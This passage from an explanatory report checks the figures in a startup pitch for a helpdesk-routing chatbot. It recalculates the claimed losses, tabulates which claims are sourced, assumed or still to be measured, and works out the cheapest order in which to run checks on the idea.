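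The $62,500 is the loss from a one-hour delay on one percentage point of the 125,000 tickets. That is 1,250 tickets, and the delay costs $50 per ticket if the employee can do no other work. The original pitch's 40% and six hours would still produce its $15 million loss (40 × 6 × $62,500), but buyers can now use their own numbers. At 10% and two hours, the loss would be $1.25 million.

The table shows the status of each figure in the pitch that Xu and colleagues published, with the cheapest useful check.

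| Original figure | Status | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of tickets misrouted | Still to be measured | Read a random sample of 200 tickets from one helpdesk |
| Six-hour delay | Still to be measured | In the same log, compare misrouted tickets with similar ones that went to the right team |
| $15 million loss | Estimated from stated assumptions | Insert the buyer's ticket volume and wages, and ask a few employees what they did while waiting |
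| 70% cut in misrouting | Still to be measured | Run the software on old tickets and compare its choices with the teams that resolved them |
| $10 million saving | Estimated from stated assumptions | Recalculate once the other figures are known |
| "$10B+" market | Sourced, as $13.6 billion | Open the vendor's page and read what its market includes |

Reading 200 tickets at a minute each would take a little over three hours. If 80 of them had gone to the wrong team, the true misrouting rate at that helpdesk would probably be between 33% and 47%, or between 6% and 14% if 20 had. That is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one, though a sample from one helpdesk can't establish the rate for all large companies.

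Running the software on old tickets is much cheaper than a controlled trial, but it would test only the routing. Employees may describe their problems to a chatbot differently than they did in those tickets, and a correctly routed ticket can still wait in a queue.

The rewritten pitch leaves out the 70% and $10 million figures because both depend on how well software that doesn't exist would work. A buyer can instead calculate how well it would need to work. If the chatbot cost $500,000 a year (an invented price) and each misrouting caused a two-hour delay, it would pay for itself by cutting the misrouting rate by four percentage points. The pitch also omits the claims that no rival has this kind of routing and that the patent blocks copying.

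This version describes the same product, so its clarity score shouldn't change. On the proposed scale, its support score would rise only from 0 to 1, because the misrouting rate is still unknown. Under PBIG's actual criteria, it might score lower than the original, since a conditional loss is less impressive than a stated loss of $15 million.

### Labels that need checking too

A model can label a figure "sourced" or "assumed" as easily as it can write "40%". Onweller and colleagues found that even leading models often cite pages that don't support their claims, so a "sourced" label should be trusted only after a person, or a program with access to the source, has checked the claim against it.

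The label "assumed" can also mislead. The 125,000 tickets in the rewritten pitch were calculated backwards from the original $15 million, but a buyer who sees only the label could take them for a reasonable starting point. Stating the assumption does let the buyer replace the number, and an estimate whose inputs the buyer can't replace deserves much less trust.

Even cheap checks may be too expensive for early ideas. Most of a hundred pitches will fail for obvious reasons, such as an existing product that does the same thing, and three hours spent on tickets for each would be largely wasted. It makes sense to begin with checks that are quick and likely to end the matter. If each check can rule out an idea independently of the others, the order that takes the least time on average runs from the highest to the lowest value of:

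chance that the check rules out the idea ÷ time it takes

Suppose an hour reading rivals' documentation has a 40% chance of ruling out VerticalIQ, and three hours reading a ticket log have a 50% chance (both figures are invented). The chance per hour is 0.40 for the documentation and 0.17 for the log, so the documentation should come first. The average time is then 1 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.8 hours, compared with 3 + 0.5 × 1, or 3.5 hours, in the opposite order. Confirming the market size takes five minutes but would rarely rule out the idea, because a chatbot can fail in a $13 billion market as easily as in a $10 billion one.
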